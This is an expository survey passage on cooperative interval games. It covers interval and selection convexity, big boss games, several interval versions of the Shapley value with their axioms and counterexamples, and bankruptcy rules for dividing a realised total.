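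The interval Weber set consists of all weighted averages of the interval marginal vectors. In a convex interval game it lies inside the interval core but can be smaller, whereas in ordinary convex games the two sets are equal. Suppose two players have solo worths of [0, 1] each and a joint worth of [2, 4]. The marginal vectors are ([0, 1], [2, 3]) and ([2, 3], [0, 1]), so every weighted average gives each player an interval of width 1. The interval core also contains ([0.5, 1.75], [1.5, 2.25]), in which player 1 bears more of the uncertainty than player 2.

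The interval Weber set misses this agreement because it applies the same weights to the low ends and the high ends. In the agreement, the order in which player 1 arrives first has weight ¾ in the low ends and ⅝ in the high ends. The "square" operation pairs low ends a with high ends b whenever a ≤ b, so the weights can differ. Alparslan Gök and colleagues apply it to the Weber sets of L and U, call the result the square Weber set and prove that it equals the interval core in every convex interval game. Their proof uses only the convexity of L and U, which makes each game's Weber set equal to its core.

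They also use this result to argue, incorrectly, that the interval core is additive for convex games, meaning that every agreement for two combined ventures is the sum of an agreement for each. Suppose two players earn exactly 1 together in venture A and nothing alone. In venture B, player 1 earns [0, 1] and player 2 contributes nothing. Both games are convex. The interval core of A contains only fixed payoffs, and the interval core of B contains only ([0, 1], [0, 0]), so player 2 gets a fixed amount in any sum of agreements. The combined game has worths of [0, 1] for player 1, [0, 0] for player 2 and [1, 2] for both. Its interval core includes ([1, 1], [0, 1]), in which player 2 takes on the uncertainty of venture B and pays player 1 for it out of the proceeds of A. Their proof splits the low ends and the high ends between the ventures separately, without checking that each resulting low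 end is at most its high end.

A more reliable consequence of convexity is that the worth of every coalition can be divided among its members so that nobody's interval gets worse when others join. Alparslan Gök and colleagues consider schemes of this kind. In a convex game, every element of the interval Weber set is the full group's division in such a scheme. If three players earn nothing alone, [2, 4] in any pair and [9, 15] all together, equal division gives each player [1, 2] in a pair and [3, 5] in the full group, so no pair has a reason to keep the third player out.

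*Some Characterizations of Convex Interval Games* adds two tests, based on superadditivity and exactness. The first test considers a new game for each group T, in which each coalition of the other players is worth the amount it adds to T. The original game is convex exactly when, for every T, both this new game and its length game are superadditive. The second test requires that, in every smaller game formed by some of the players, each coalition has an interval-core agreement that gives it exactly its own interval. The length game of each smaller game must have the corresponding property.

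### Every selection convex

Bok and Hladík argue that the classes above may contain games whose selections have nothing to do with the property in the name. They therefore call an interval game *selection convex* if every selection is a convex game. There are infinitely many selections, but one inequality for each pair of coalitions is enough. *An interval game is selection convex exactly when*

U(S) + U(T) ≤ L(S ∪ T) + L(S ∩ T)

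*for all coalitions S and T neither of which contains the other.*

Suppose the inequality holds, and let v be any selection. Then v(S) + v(T) is at most the left-hand side, and v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) is at least the right-hand side, so v satisfies the convexity condition for S and T. If one coalition contains the other, the condition is an identity. Conversely, suppose the inequality fails for some S and T. Since neither contains the other, S, T, S ∪ T and S ∩ T are four different coalitions, so there is a selection in which S and T have their highest worths and the other two have their lowest. This selection is not convex.

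The restriction on S and T is needed because the inequality with S = T would require U(S) ≤ L(S), so no worth could be uncertain.

The same argument works for two weaker properties. Every selection is monotonic, meaning that no coalition earns less than a smaller one inside it, exactly when U(S) ≤ L(T) for every coalition T that contains S and at least one more player. The argument also proves the earlier test for selection superadditive games, whose selections are all superadditive. Every selection convex game is selection superadditive, and if no worth can be negative, every selection superadditive game is also selection monotonic.

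Bok restates selection convexity in terms of what a player adds. For all coalitions S and T without player i, where T contains S and at least one more player,

U(S ∪ i) − L(S) ≤ L(T ∪ i) − U(T).

The left-hand side is the most that player i could add to S, and the right-hand side is the least that player i could add to T. They are the upper endpoint of one Moore difference and the lower endpoint of another.

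### Neither class contains the other

With two players, both definitions limit the sum of the two solo widths. Interval convexity requires this sum to be at most the width of the joint interval. Selection convexity requires it to be at most L(12) − L(1) − L(2), the gain from cooperation in the lower game. The partners' solo widths add up to 5. The joint interval has width 2, and the gain in the lower game is 10 − 1 − 2 = 7, so the game is selection convex but not interval convex.

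| Solo worths | Joint worth | Interval convex? | Selection convex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3] and [2, 5] (the partners) | [10, 12] | No: 2 + 3 > 2 | Yes: 3 + 5 ≤ 10 |
| [0, 1] and [0, 1] | [2, 3] | No: 1 + 1 > 1 | Yes: 1 + 1 ≤ 2 |
| [0, 1] and [0, 1] | [0, 2] | Yes: 1 + 1 ≤ 2 | No: 1 + 1 > 0 |
| [0, 1] and [0, 1] | [2, 4] | Yes: 1 + 1 ≤ 2 | Yes: 1 + 1 ≤ 2 |
| [20, 60] and [30, 70] (uncertain estate) | [100, 140] | No: 40 + 40 > 40 | No: 60 + 70 > 100 |

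The game with joint worth [0, 2] has a selection in which each player earns 1 alone and the two earn 0 together. This selection is not even superadditive, although the interval game is convex.

Bok and Hladík show that neither class contains the other for any larger number of players either. If every coalition of s players has the worth [0, s], the game is interval convex but not selection convex. If it has the worth [2^s − 2, 2^s − 1], the game is selection convex but not interval convex, because every width is 1. (They describe this length game as convex and change w(N) to an exact worth to break the convexity, but the change is unnecessary.)

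A game can stop being interval convex when the players learn more. If the players whose joint worth is [2, 4] find out that it is exactly 3, the width of that interval falls to 0 and their game is no longer interval convex. A selection convex game stays selection convex whatever the players learn, because narrowing an interval only removes selections.

A game with a player who adds nothing to any coalition is selection convex only if every worth is a single number. Suppose player 1 can earn [1, 2] alone and player 2 adds nothing. Selection convexity requires U(1) + U(2) ≤ L(12), which becomes 2 ≤ 1. The condition fails because a selection may assign 2 to player 1 alone and 1 to the two players together. The game is still interval convex, as is any sum of games in each of which every coalition containing a certain group earns the same non-negative interval and every other coalition earns nothing.

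### What convexity guarantees about the cores

Interval convexity guarantees a non-empty interval core, and therefore a non-empty selection core. But it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular selection that lies between the lower and upper games, as the game with joint worth [0, 2] shows.

Selection convexity guarantees more about the cores. Every selection has a non-empty core, so the game is strongly balanced and both the selection core and the interval core are non-empty. If the total is known exactly, the strong core is non-empty too. The players can also agree on an order of arrival in advance and, once they know all the worths, pay each player what that player added to the coalition on joining. This division is stable whatever the worths are. For example, partner 1 could arrive first and receive what they would have earned alone, with the rest going to partner 2.

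But the players may not be able to write such a rule as an interval agreement. If partner 2 arrives first in the partners' game, partner 1's contribution would be "[8, 7]", which is not an interval because its lower bound exceeds its upper bound. Under either kind of convexity, the interval core and the selection core allow different payoffs whenever a coalition smaller than N has an uncertain worth, because the lower game is convex in both classes.

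The appropriate definition depends on how the worths vary. If they vary independently, every selection is possible, and only selection convexity ensures that the true game is convex. If they rise together, the possible games are the mixtures (1 − θ)L + θU with θ between 0 and 1. These are all convex exactly when L and U are, so supermodularity is enough. The worths rise together in the game of the two creditors with claims of 70 and 80, where they are E − 80, E − 70 and E when the estate is E. Both stricter definitions exclude this game, although every possible version of it is convex.

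### Big boss games

In many markets a newcomer adds less to a large group than to a small one. *Big boss interval games* (Alparslan-Gok, Brânzei and Tijs, 2011) studies markets in which one powerful player faces others who can gain only by working with that player. In an ordinary big boss game, coalitions without the boss earn nothing, and adding players never lowers a coalition's earnings. When a group leaves a coalition and the boss stays, the coalition loses at least the sum of what it would lose if each member of the group left alone. An interval game is a big boss interval game if its lower game and its length game are both big boss games with the same boss. Examples are the glove game, where the owner of the right-hand glove is the boss, and a farm where a landlord hires landless peasants and each extra peasant adds less than the one before.

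These games have an interval core that one can write down at once. Let M_i = w(N) − w(N without i) be what player i adds to the grand coalition. *The interval core consists of all interval imputations in which M_i is weakly better than the payoff of every player i other than the boss.*

The condition is necessary because the players other than i must receive an interval weakly better than their coalition's worth, which leaves at most M_i for player i. It is also sufficient. A coalition without the boss has a worth of [0, 0], and every interval imputation gives it at least that. A coalition S with the boss receives w(N) minus the payoffs of the players outside S. These payoffs total at most the sum of those players' M_i, which by the condition on leavers is at most w(N) − w(S) at each end. So S receives an interval weakly better than w(S).

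In Alparslan Gök's example, player 3 owns a storehouse with room for one container. Storing player 1's container is worth [10, 30], and storing player 2's is worth [50, 70]. Storing player 2's is the best use of the space, so w(N) = [50, 70]. Player 1 adds nothing, and player 2 adds [50, 70] − [10, 30] = [40, 40]. Player 1 therefore gets nothing in any stable agreement, and player 2 gets some interval between 0 and 40. A natural compromise gives player 2 a fixed 20 and the owner [30, 50].

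The figure of 40 depends on partial subtraction, which assumes that the two benefits are high or low together. If player 2 has secured a fixed 40, and the benefits turn out to be 50 for player 2's container and 30 for player 1's, the owner is left with 10 and could do better by storing player 1's container.

Alparslan Gök and colleagues also show that every interval-core agreement extends to a scheme covering all coalitions that contain the boss, in which the boss's interval never gets worse as the coalition grows and nobody else's gets better. The proof in Alparslan Gök's thesis assumes that each payoff is a multiple of M_i, but player 2's stable payoff [10, 20] is not a multiple of [40, 40]. The result still holds, because for smaller coalitions one can keep the upper end of each other player's interval and raise the lower end as far as that upper end and the player's contribution in the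 lower game allow. *On big boss fuzzy interval games* (Alparslan Gök and Özcan, 2023) extends the model to fuzzy intervals.

### Runways and queues

When planes share the cost of a runway, L, U and the length game are concave instead of convex, because costs reverse the inequalities. In Alparslan Gök's example, a small plane needs only the first piece of the runway, which costs [30, 45]. A medium plane also needs a second piece, which costs [20, 40], and a large plane needs those two and a third, which costs [100, 120]. If the planes that use each piece split its cost equally, the small, medium and large planes pay [10, 15], [20, 35] and [120, 155] respectively. Splitting the costs this way always gives a division in the interval core.

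The game is not selection concave. In one selection, the runway costs 50 for the medium plane alone and 85 for the small and medium planes together. This selection is impossible because both costs are for the same runway.

The other application is a queue of jobs for one machine. Suppose job 1 comes first and takes 2 hours, and job 2 takes 3 hours. Until their jobs are finished, the owner of job 1 loses between 2 and 4 per hour and the owner of job 2 loses between 12 and 21. Swapping the jobs saves owner 2 between 24 and 42 and costs owner 1 between 6 and 12. Alparslan Gök takes the partial difference, [18, 30], as the worth of the pair, and an equal split gives each owner [9, 15]. She proves that all games built from such gains are convex.

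The interval [18, 30] is too narrow if the hourly costs vary separately. If they are 4 and 12, the swap saves only 24 − 12 = 12. Moore's subtraction gives the correct range, [12, 36].

Partial subtraction can also leave the game undefined. If the owners learn that job 2's hourly cost is at most 13, the partial difference becomes "[18, 14]", which is not an interval. The swap is still certain to save money, since by Moore's subtraction the gain lies in [12, 20].

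## The Shapley value under interval worths

An interval game can have many stable divisions, but the players must settle on one. For ordinary games, the best-known way to choose is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. The Shapley value φ(v) is the average of the marginal vectors over all n! orders in which the players can arrive.

The members of a coalition S can arrive before player i in |S|! orders, and the remaining players can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. Therefore

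φ_i(v) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ i) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over all coalitions S without player i. With two players, each gets their solo worth plus half of what they gain by cooperating. In the partners' lower game the marginal vectors are (1, 9) and (8, 2), so the Shapley value is (4.5, 5.5). In the upper game it is (5, 7).

Shapley proved that only this rule has four properties:

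- Efficiency: the payoffs add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amounts to the same coalitions get the same payoff.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if two games are added together, each player's payoffs add up too.

In 1985 H. Peyton Young replaced the null player and additivity axioms with strong monotonicity: if a player adds at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another, the player must get at least as much in the first game. None of these axioms requires the payoffs to be in the core. The Shapley value is in the core of every convex game, but it can lie outside the core in other games. If two players each own a left glove, a third owns a right glove, and a pair sells for p, the Shapley value gives p/6 to each owner of a left glove, while the only core payoff gives everything to the owner of the right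 one.

### Averaging with partial subtraction

Alparslan Gök and colleagues extended the Shapley value to size monotonic interval games, in which a coalition's interval never narrows when players join. The interval Shapley value is the average of the interval marginal vectors, which all exist in these games.

In *An Axiomatization of the Interval Shapley Value*, Palanci, Alparslan Gök and Weber work through an example in which player 1 earns 7 alone or with player 3, players 1 and 2 together earn [12, 17], all three earn [24, 29], and every other coalition earns nothing.

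| Order of arrival | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | [7, 7] | [5, 10] | [12, 12] |
| 1, 3, 2 | [7, 7] | [17, 22] | [0, 0] |
| 2, 1, 3 | [12, 17] | [0, 0] | [12, 12] |
| 2, 3, 1 | [24, 29] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| 3, 1, 2 | [7, 7] | [17, 22] | [0, 0] |
| 3, 2, 1 | [24, 29] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| Average | [13.5, 16] | [6.5, 9] | [4, 4] |

Each row adds up to [24, 29], and so does the average, so the value is efficient. Partial subtraction treats the lower and upper endpoints separately, so player i's interval is [φ_i(L), φ_i(U)]. Player 3 gets exactly 4 because the method computes its contribution to players 1 and 2 as 24 − 12 or 29 − 17, both 12. If the pair could earn 17 in a year when all three earn 24, player 3 would add only 7.

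In the partners' game the average does not exist, because w(12) − w(2) is undefined. But the Shapley values of the lower and upper games exist, and they form proper intervals. Partner 1 gets [4.5, 5] and partner 2 gets [5.5, 7], which add up to [10, 12].

Ishihara and Shino (2023), in *Some Properties of Interval Shapley Values*, call the size monotonic games the largest possible domain for this value. That is true when the value is defined by subtraction, but the formula [φ_i(L), φ_i(U)] also works for some games that are not size monotonic. Since φ(U) − φ(L) is the Shapley value of the length game, the formula gives proper intervals exactly when no player has a negative Shapley value there. The partners' Shapley values in the length game are 0.5 and 1.5.

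### Axioms, and a limit they impose

*The interval Shapley value* (2010), by Alparslan Gök, Branzei and Tijs, gave the first axioms for the value, which were additivity, efficiency, symmetry and a dummy-player property. The last requires that a player who adds exactly their own interval to every coalition receive that interval. The theorem covered only sums of games, each of which gives the same interval to every coalition containing a certain group and nothing to the others. Ishihara and Shino show that few games are such sums. Suppose three players' solo intervals have width 2, the pairs' intervals have width d, and the joint interval has width 6. The game is size monotonic for every d from 2 to 6, but it is such a sum only for d = 4.

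Ishihara and Shino prove that the same four axioms uniquely determine the interval Shapley value on all size monotonic games. Their proof adds suitable games to w until every term is easy to evaluate, and it works unchanged on the wider class of games for which [φ_i(L), φ_i(U)] is always an interval.

No rule that assigns intervals satisfies the four axioms in every interval game. Suppose two players have solo worths [0, 4] and [0, 0] and a joint worth of [3, 5]. Add a game in which only the two together have a non-zero worth, [−3, −1]. By symmetry and efficiency, each player gets [−1.5, −0.5] from the added game. In the sum of the two games, player 1 has a worth of [0, 4] both alone and with player 2, so player 2 is a dummy and must get [0, 0]. By additivity, player 2's interval in the original game plus [−1.5, −0.5] would have to equal [0, 0]. This is impossible, because the sum of two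 intervals is at least as wide as each of them. In the original game, the formula would give player 2 "[1.5, 0.5]", which is not a valid interval, because player 2's Shapley value falls from 1.5 to 0.5 as the worths rise from their lower to their upper bounds.

Ishihara and Shino also give an interval version of Young's theorem for size monotonic games, using efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. Their proof has a gap because it removes one coalition's worth at a time by partial subtraction, and the game that remains need not be size monotonic. For example, if two players have [0, 1] each and [2, 3] together, removing player 1's interval leaves [0, 1] for player 2 and [2, 2] for the two together.

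The theorem is still true. The induction can start from a game that treats all players alike, instead of a game without any worths. A group's bonus is the amount it adds beyond the smaller groups inside it. In the starting game's length game, every group of a given size has the largest bonus that any group of that size has in the length game of w. Replacing these bonuses with the true ones, in any order, never makes a larger coalition's interval narrower than a smaller one's.

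Palanci and colleagues use different axioms: efficiency, the null-player property and fairness. Fairness requires that if two players are interchangeable in one game, adding that game to any other changes both players' payoffs by the same amount. An equal split of w(N) satisfies efficiency and fairness, but it gives null players a share. An interval version of the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight, satisfies the null-player property and fairness but not efficiency. In the example above, its payoffs add up to [21, 26] instead of [24, 29].

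### The range over all selections

A player's contributions can also be calculated with Moore's subtraction, which is always possible. Han, Sun and Xu did this in *A new approach of cooperative interval games*, and Mareš had defined the corresponding value for fuzzy worths in 2001. For the partners it gives

partner 1: ½[1, 3] + ½([10, 12] ⊖ [2, 5]) = ½[1, 3] + ½[5, 10] = [3, 6.5],

partner 2: ½[2, 5] + ½([10, 12] ⊖ [1, 3]) = ½[2, 5] + ½[7, 11] = [4.5, 8].

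Bok proved that *player i's Moore value is the set of all Shapley values φ_i(v) that player i can have in a selection v.* Each coalition's worth appears once in the formula for φ_i(v), with a plus sign if the coalition contains player i and a minus sign if it does not. Player i's Shapley value is therefore highest when every coalition with player i has its highest worth and every other coalition has its lowest. Moore's subtraction combines the same endpoints. These worths form a selection, and moving them gradually to the opposite endpoints produces every value in between.

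The two payoff intervals add up to [7.5, 14.5], although the business can earn only between 10 and 12. Partner 1's highest payoff is 6.5, in the selection with solo worths 3 and 2 and a joint worth of 12. Partner 2's highest payoff is 8, in the selection with solo worths 1 and 5 and the same joint worth. The payoffs add up to 12 in each selection, but the partners cannot both get their highest payoffs because these come from different selections.

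Gallardo and Jiménez-Losada, in *A characterization of the Shapley value for cooperative games*, calculate the excess for fuzzy worths, of which intervals are a special case. At each end, the sum of the players' Moore values differs from w(N) by the average width of the single players' intervals, plus the average width of the pairs' intervals, and so on up to the coalitions that lack one player. For the partners this is (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5. In any one selection, the worth of a smaller coalition cancels out because its members together gain from it what the outsiders lose. In the sum of the highest payoffs, the members' payoffs use the coalition's highest worth and the outsiders' payoffs use its lowest, so its width remains. The Moore value is therefore efficient only if every coalition smaller than N has an exact worth.

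Svitek, Kosheleva and Kreinovich, in *Shapley Value Under Interval Uncertainty Revisited*, a talk from 2025, argue for the same range. Suppose person 1 can earn [0, 1] alone, person 2 can earn nothing alone, and the two together can earn [0, 1]. The formula with the lower and upper games gives person 2 nothing. But the true worths may be 0 for person 1 alone and 1 for the two together, in which case both contribute equally and should get ½ each. Two coalitions with the same interval need not have the same worth. The range for person 2 is [−½, ½], which includes the opposite case, in which person 1 earns 1 alone and person 2's arrival destroys it. (The weights printed in the slides are slightly wrong, but the idea does not depend on them.)

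This argument assumes that the worths can vary independently. In the glove game with one price p between 10 and 20, player 1's Shapley value is p/6, which lies between 1.67 and 3.33. The interval Shapley value is this range. The Moore value is [−1.67, 6.67], because it includes selections in which players 2 and 3 sell their pair for 20 while all three players sell theirs for 10. Player 1's contribution is negative in those selections but not at any single price.

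### What the axioms of the Moore value determine

Han, Sun and Xu weakened two of Shapley's properties. The payoffs need only add up to an interval with the same midpoint as w(N), and a null player, whose arrival leaves every interval unchanged, gets an interval centred on zero. Together with symmetry and additivity, these properties determine only the midpoints of the payoffs. Han, Sun and Xu thought they determined the Moore value, and Ishihara and Shino report that Gallardo and Jiménez-Losada corrected this in 2018.

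A simple rule shows why. It replaces every interval with its midpoint and gives each player the Shapley value of the resulting ordinary game. For the partners, the payoffs are 4.75 and 6.25, single numbers rather than intervals. The rule is symmetric and additive, its payoffs add up to the midpoint of w(N), and a null player gets zero.

Bok found the condition on null players unnatural and replaced it with one about *total* null players, who add exactly zero in every selection. Bok states that the Moore value is the only value with this property and the other three, but the midpoint rule also satisfies all four. The proof derives Han, Sun and Xu's condition from the new one and then relies on their theorem, so it has the same error. The new axiom is also weaker than it looks, because a game can have a total null player only if it has no uncertainty. If player i adds zero in every selection,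 then w(S) and w(S ∪ i) must be the same single number for every coalition S without i.

Ishihara and Shino's own axioms for the Moore value are symmetry, the midpoint version of efficiency, and strong monotonicity with Moore's subtraction. These axioms also determine only the midpoints, as stated in the theorem.

Gallardo and Jiménez-Losada later found six properties that determine the whole interval. Besides additivity and equal treatment, they require that:

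- the payoffs add up to w(N) plus an interval centred on zero;
- a null player gets an interval centred on zero;
- a player whose contributions are all non-negative, even at their low ends, gets a non-negative interval, and similarly for non-positive contributions;
- if every coalition might earn zero, every player might get zero.

The midpoint rule fails the condition on the sum, because a single number cannot equal w(N) plus another interval if w(N) has positive width. It also fails the last condition. Gallardo and Jiménez-Losada show that none of the six conditions is redundant. For example, giving the players their Moore contributions in one fixed order of arrival satisfies every condition except equal treatment.

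They reject exact efficiency on principle, because if w(N) is a single number, efficient interval payoffs must be single numbers too, however uncertain the other worths are. In the bankruptcy with an estate of 100 and claims in [60, 70] and [80, 90], the Shapley value is (40, 60) in both the lower and the upper game, but creditor 1's true Shapley value can be anything from 35 to 45, depending on the claims. The Moore value gives the creditors [35, 45] and [55, 65], which add up to [90, 110].

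### An efficient substitute

Han, Sun and Xu also proposed an "improved" value whose payoffs add up to w(N). It gives each player the midpoint of their Moore interval and divides the width of w(N) among the players in proportion to the widths of their Moore intervals. Bok takes a game from their paper in which players 1, 2 and 3 earn [0, 2], [0.5, 1.5] and [1, 2] alone. Players 1 and 2 together earn [2, 3], players 1 and 3 earn [3, 4], players 2 and 3 earn exactly 4, and all three earn [6, 7].

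| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore value | [0.92, 2.58] | [1.17, 2.83] | [1.92, 3.58] | [4, 9] |
| Improved value | [1.58, 1.92] | [1.83, 2.17] | [2.58, 2.92] | [6, 7] |
| Shapley values of L and U | [1.25, 2.25] | [2, 2] | [2.75, 2.75] | [6, 7] |

The intervals in each column have the same midpoint, so the three methods differ only in how much uncertainty they assign to each player. Bok objects that the improved value omits possible outcomes. For example, one selection gives player 1 a Shapley value of 11/12 (about 0.92), well outside [1.58, 1.92]. Such omissions occur whenever a smaller coalition has an uncertain worth, because every player's interval must then shrink.

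The objection applies equally to the Shapley values of L and U, but those belong to two selections. The ends of the improved intervals do not correspond to selections in this way, and the rule also loses additivity. Suppose only the total of three players is uncertain, with width 1. Each player then gets an interval of width ⅓. A second game, in which only player 1's solo worth is uncertain, with width 6, gives every player an exact payoff because its total is exact. But when the two games are added, player 1's interval has width 7/15 and the others' have width 4/15, although the uncertainty about the total has not changed.

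### Shapley values and the selection core

If an interval game is selection convex, meaning all its selections are convex, then the Shapley value of every selection lies in that selection's core, and therefore in the selection core. This does not prove Bok's conclusion that every payoff vector generated by the Moore value lies in the selection core, because most combinations of numbers from the players' intervals are not the Shapley value of any selection.

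The game with solo worths [0, 1] and [0, 1] and joint worth [2, 3] is a counterexample. It is selection convex, and each player's Moore value is ½[0, 1] + ½[1, 3] = [0.5, 2]. The generated vectors fill a square that contains (0.5, 0.5), which sums to 1, but the players always have at least 2 to divide. The partners' game is also a counterexample, since (3, 4.5) sums to only 7.5.

If we keep only the vectors that add up to a possible worth of the grand coalition, the claim holds for two or three players, by the selection convexity inequalities, but fails for four. Suppose four players can earn [0, 1] each alone, exactly 2 in any pair, exactly 4 in any group of three, and [6, 8] all together. The game is selection convex, and every player's Moore value is [1.25, 2.25]. The vector (1.25, 1.25, 1.25, 2.25) adds up to 6, which is a possible total, but the first three players together get 3.75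 and could earn 4 without the fourth.

The Shapley values of the selections form a smaller set than the box of generated vectors. For the partners, they are the divisions of a total t, with 10 ≤ t ≤ 12, in which partner 1's payoff minus partner 2's lies between 1 − 5 = −4 and 3 − 2 = 1. This set is a tilted rectangle of area 5, while the box is the square [3, 6.5] × [4.5, 8], of area 12.25. When the business earns 10, partner 1's Shapley value lies between 3 and 5.5, and when it earns 12, between 4 and 6.5.

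### One division for each total

Shino, Ishihara and Yamauchi (2022), in *Shapley Mapping and Its Axiomatizations in n-Person Cooperative Interval Games*, do not assign intervals at all. Their Shapley mapping assigns one payoff vector to each possible total t. If t lies a fraction α of the way from L(N) to U(N), the mapping assumes that every other worth lies the same fraction of the way through its interval, and takes the Shapley value of that selection:

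σ(t) = (1 − α)·φ(L) + α·φ(U).

For the partners, a total of 10 gives (4.5, 5.5), a total of 11 gives (4.75, 6.25) and a total of 12 gives (5, 7). The payoffs always add up to the total t, and the definition needs no subtraction of intervals. In size monotonic games, each player's payoff rises from the low end to the high end of their interval Shapley value as t increases. In the game where player 2 would have received "[1.5, 0.5]", player 2's payoff falls from 1.5 when the total is 3 to 0.5 when it is 5.

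Shino and colleagues prove that this is the only mapping that is efficient and symmetric, gives null players zero, and is additive when two games have the same α. They explain the last condition with a common factor such as the weather, which moves all harvests from their worst to their best together. Their second theorem requires additivity only when one of the two games is exact, and adds a separability axiom. This axiom requires that each player get a fixed share of the total if every worth is a known number multiplied by the same uncertain factor.

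The fraction α represents an assumption about how worths move together, not an attitude to risk like the optimism weights of the earlier two-player rule. If the worths rise in step and the lower and upper games are convex, the mapping always gives a core payoff of the true game.

The mapping does not cover games in which the total is exact but other worths are not, because the total then gives no information about α. Shino and colleagues exclude this case as degenerate, but this case includes bankruptcies with a known estate and uncertain claims. In the example with claims in [60, 70] and [80, 90], any α gives (40, 60). But if the second claim is known to be 80, the choice of α matters, because creditor 1 gets 45 in the lower game and 40 in the upper game.

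### Efficiency, coverage or existence

Tsurumi, Kubota and Inuiguchi, in *協力区間ゲームにおける解* ("Solutions in cooperative interval games"), list five Shapley values for interval games, including the interval, Moore and improved versions. The definitions vary mainly because payoff intervals can both contain every Shapley value a player might have and add up to w(N) only if every coalition smaller than N has an exact worth. To contain every such value, the intervals must be at least as wide as the Moore intervals, but to add up to w(N), their widths must add up to the width of w(N).

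| Method | Games in which it exists | Do the payoffs add up to w(N)? | Partner 1 | Partner 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial subtraction | Size monotonic | Yes | Undefined | Undefined |
| Shapley values of L and U | Those whose length game has no negative Shapley value | Yes | [4.5, 5] | [5.5, 7] |
| Moore value | All | No | [3, 6.5] | [4.5, 8] |
| Improved value | All | Yes | [4.25, 5.25] | [5.75, 6.75] |
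| Shapley mapping | All except those where only smaller coalitions are uncertain | Yes, at each total | 4.5 to 5 | 5.5 to 7 |

Among the interval values, only the Moore value contains the Shapley vector of every selection. The set of these vectors exists for every game, and each vector divides its selection's total exactly, but the set leaves the players with many divisions to choose from, as a core does.

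How useful coverage is depends on which selections can occur. Ishihara and Shino give a game in which every worth is a known number times [6, 12]. If a single factor between 6 and 12 applies to all the worths, player 1's Shapley value is 4 times that factor, so its exact range is [24, 48]. The Moore value gives player 1 [7, 65], and the payoffs it gives all the players add up to [48, 222], although the game's total lies between 90 and 180. If each coalition has its own factor, [7, 65] is the exact range, and player 1's Shapley value could fall far outside [24, 48].

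Recent work has not settled on one method. *Cost allocations in interval inventory situations* (2025) uses the value based on partial subtraction to share inventory costs and describes the Shapley value as well defined only for size monotonic games. Svitek and colleagues prefer the range over selections. In the fuzzy models that Özcan and Weber surveyed in 2026, the counterpart of partial subtraction is the Hukuhara difference, the quantity added to one fuzzy interval to obtain another. One recent fuzzy Shapley value relies on this difference, which, like partial subtraction, does not always exist.

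## What each player is paid once the worth is known

Suppose the two partners sign a contract that promises each of them a payoff in [5, 6], and the business then earns 11. The payoffs (5, 6), (5.5, 5.5) and (6, 5) all satisfy the contract, so it must also include a rule for choosing among them. The partners have to choose the rule before they know the total, because afterwards any change that helps one partner costs the other the same amount.

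Branzei, Tijs and Alparslan Gök (2010), in *How to Handle Interval Solutions for Cooperative Interval Games*, propose two procedures, one for a total that becomes known all at once and one for a total that becomes known in stages.

### Dividing what is left over

Let [a_i, b_i] be player i's promised interval, and let R be the amount the grand coalition actually earns. Each player first receives a_i. These payments add up to L(N) and leave E = R − L(N) to divide. Player i can still receive at most d_i = b_i − a_i, and these limits add up to U(N) − L(N), which is at least E. Dividing E is therefore a bankruptcy problem, in which creditors have claims d_i on an estate E that may be too small to cover them. Any bankruptcy rule that gives each creditor between zero and the full claim keeps each player's total payment inside the promised interval.

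Three rules are standard:

- The proportional rule gives each player the same fraction of their claim.
- The constrained equal awards rule gives player i the smaller of d_i and α, where α is the number that makes the awards add up to E. Everyone gets the same amount, except players whose whole claim is smaller than that.
- The constrained equal losses rule gives player i the larger of d_i − β and 0, where β again makes the awards add up to E. Everyone falls short by the same amount, except players whose whole claim is smaller than that, who get nothing.

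Under the proportional rule, player i is paid a_i + θ(b_i − a_i), where θ = (R − L(N))/(U(N) − L(N)) is the fraction of the interval w(N) that lies below the realized total R.

In Alparslan Gök's example, players 1 and 3 can earn [20, 30] together, and players 2 and 3 can earn [50, 90]. All three together also earn [50, 90], and the other coalitions earn nothing. The players have agreed on the interval Shapley value, and the three together turn out to earn 60. Paying each player the low end of their interval uses 50, which leaves 10 to divide among players 1, 2 and 3, whose claims are the widths of their intervals: 1⅔, 16⅔ and 21⅔.

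| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised interval | [3⅓, 5] | [18⅓, 35] | [28⅓, 50] |
| Proportional | 3¾ | 22½ | 33¾ |
| Constrained equal awards | 5 | 22½ | 32½ |
| Constrained equal losses | 3⅓ | 20⅚ | 35⅚ |

As the total rises from 50 to 90, player 1 reaches 5, the top of their interval, at a total of 55 under equal awards. Under equal losses, player 1 stays at 3⅓ until the total passes 85. Players with narrow intervals do better under equal awards than under equal losses, and players with wide intervals do worse.

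Alparslan Gök suggests that players compare such payoff vectors before choosing a rule. The comparison shows them how much the choice affects their payoffs, but it won't make them agree, because at every total player 1 does best under equal awards and player 3 does best under equal losses. They therefore have to bargain over the rule as well as the intervals.

The players could also each receive the high end of their interval and then jointly give back the shortfall U(N) − R. If each gives back the same amount, up to the width of their interval, the result is again the constrained equal losses rule.

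### Payment in stages

In a long project, the players may agree on dates to evaluate its progress. They receive their low ends at the start. On each date they divide the increase in the total since the previous date, and each player's claim is the part of their width they have not yet received. Alparslan Gök applies the proportional rule to the same game with totals of 60, 65 and finally 80.

| Total so far | Amount to divide | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
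|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 3⅓ | 18⅓ | 28⅓ |
| 60 | 10 | 5/12 | 4⅙ | 5 5/12 |
| 65 | 5 | 5/24 | 2 1/12 | 2 17/24 |
| 80 | 15 | ⅝ | 6¼ | 8⅛ |
| Sum | 80 | 4 7/12 | 30⅚ | 44 7/12 |

A single payment at the end would have given the same result, because 80 is three quarters of the way from 50 to 90, and each player has received three quarters of their width. The same is true for any sequence of rising totals, because each proportional payment shrinks all the claims by the same fraction and keeps their ratios the same.

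The other two rules have this property too. Two rounds of equal awards with limits α₁ and α₂ give player i the smaller of d_i and α₁ + α₂, which is what one round with the larger estate gives. Under equal losses, each player is still owed the smaller of β and their whole claim after every round. Since β falls from round to round, only its last value affects the final awards.

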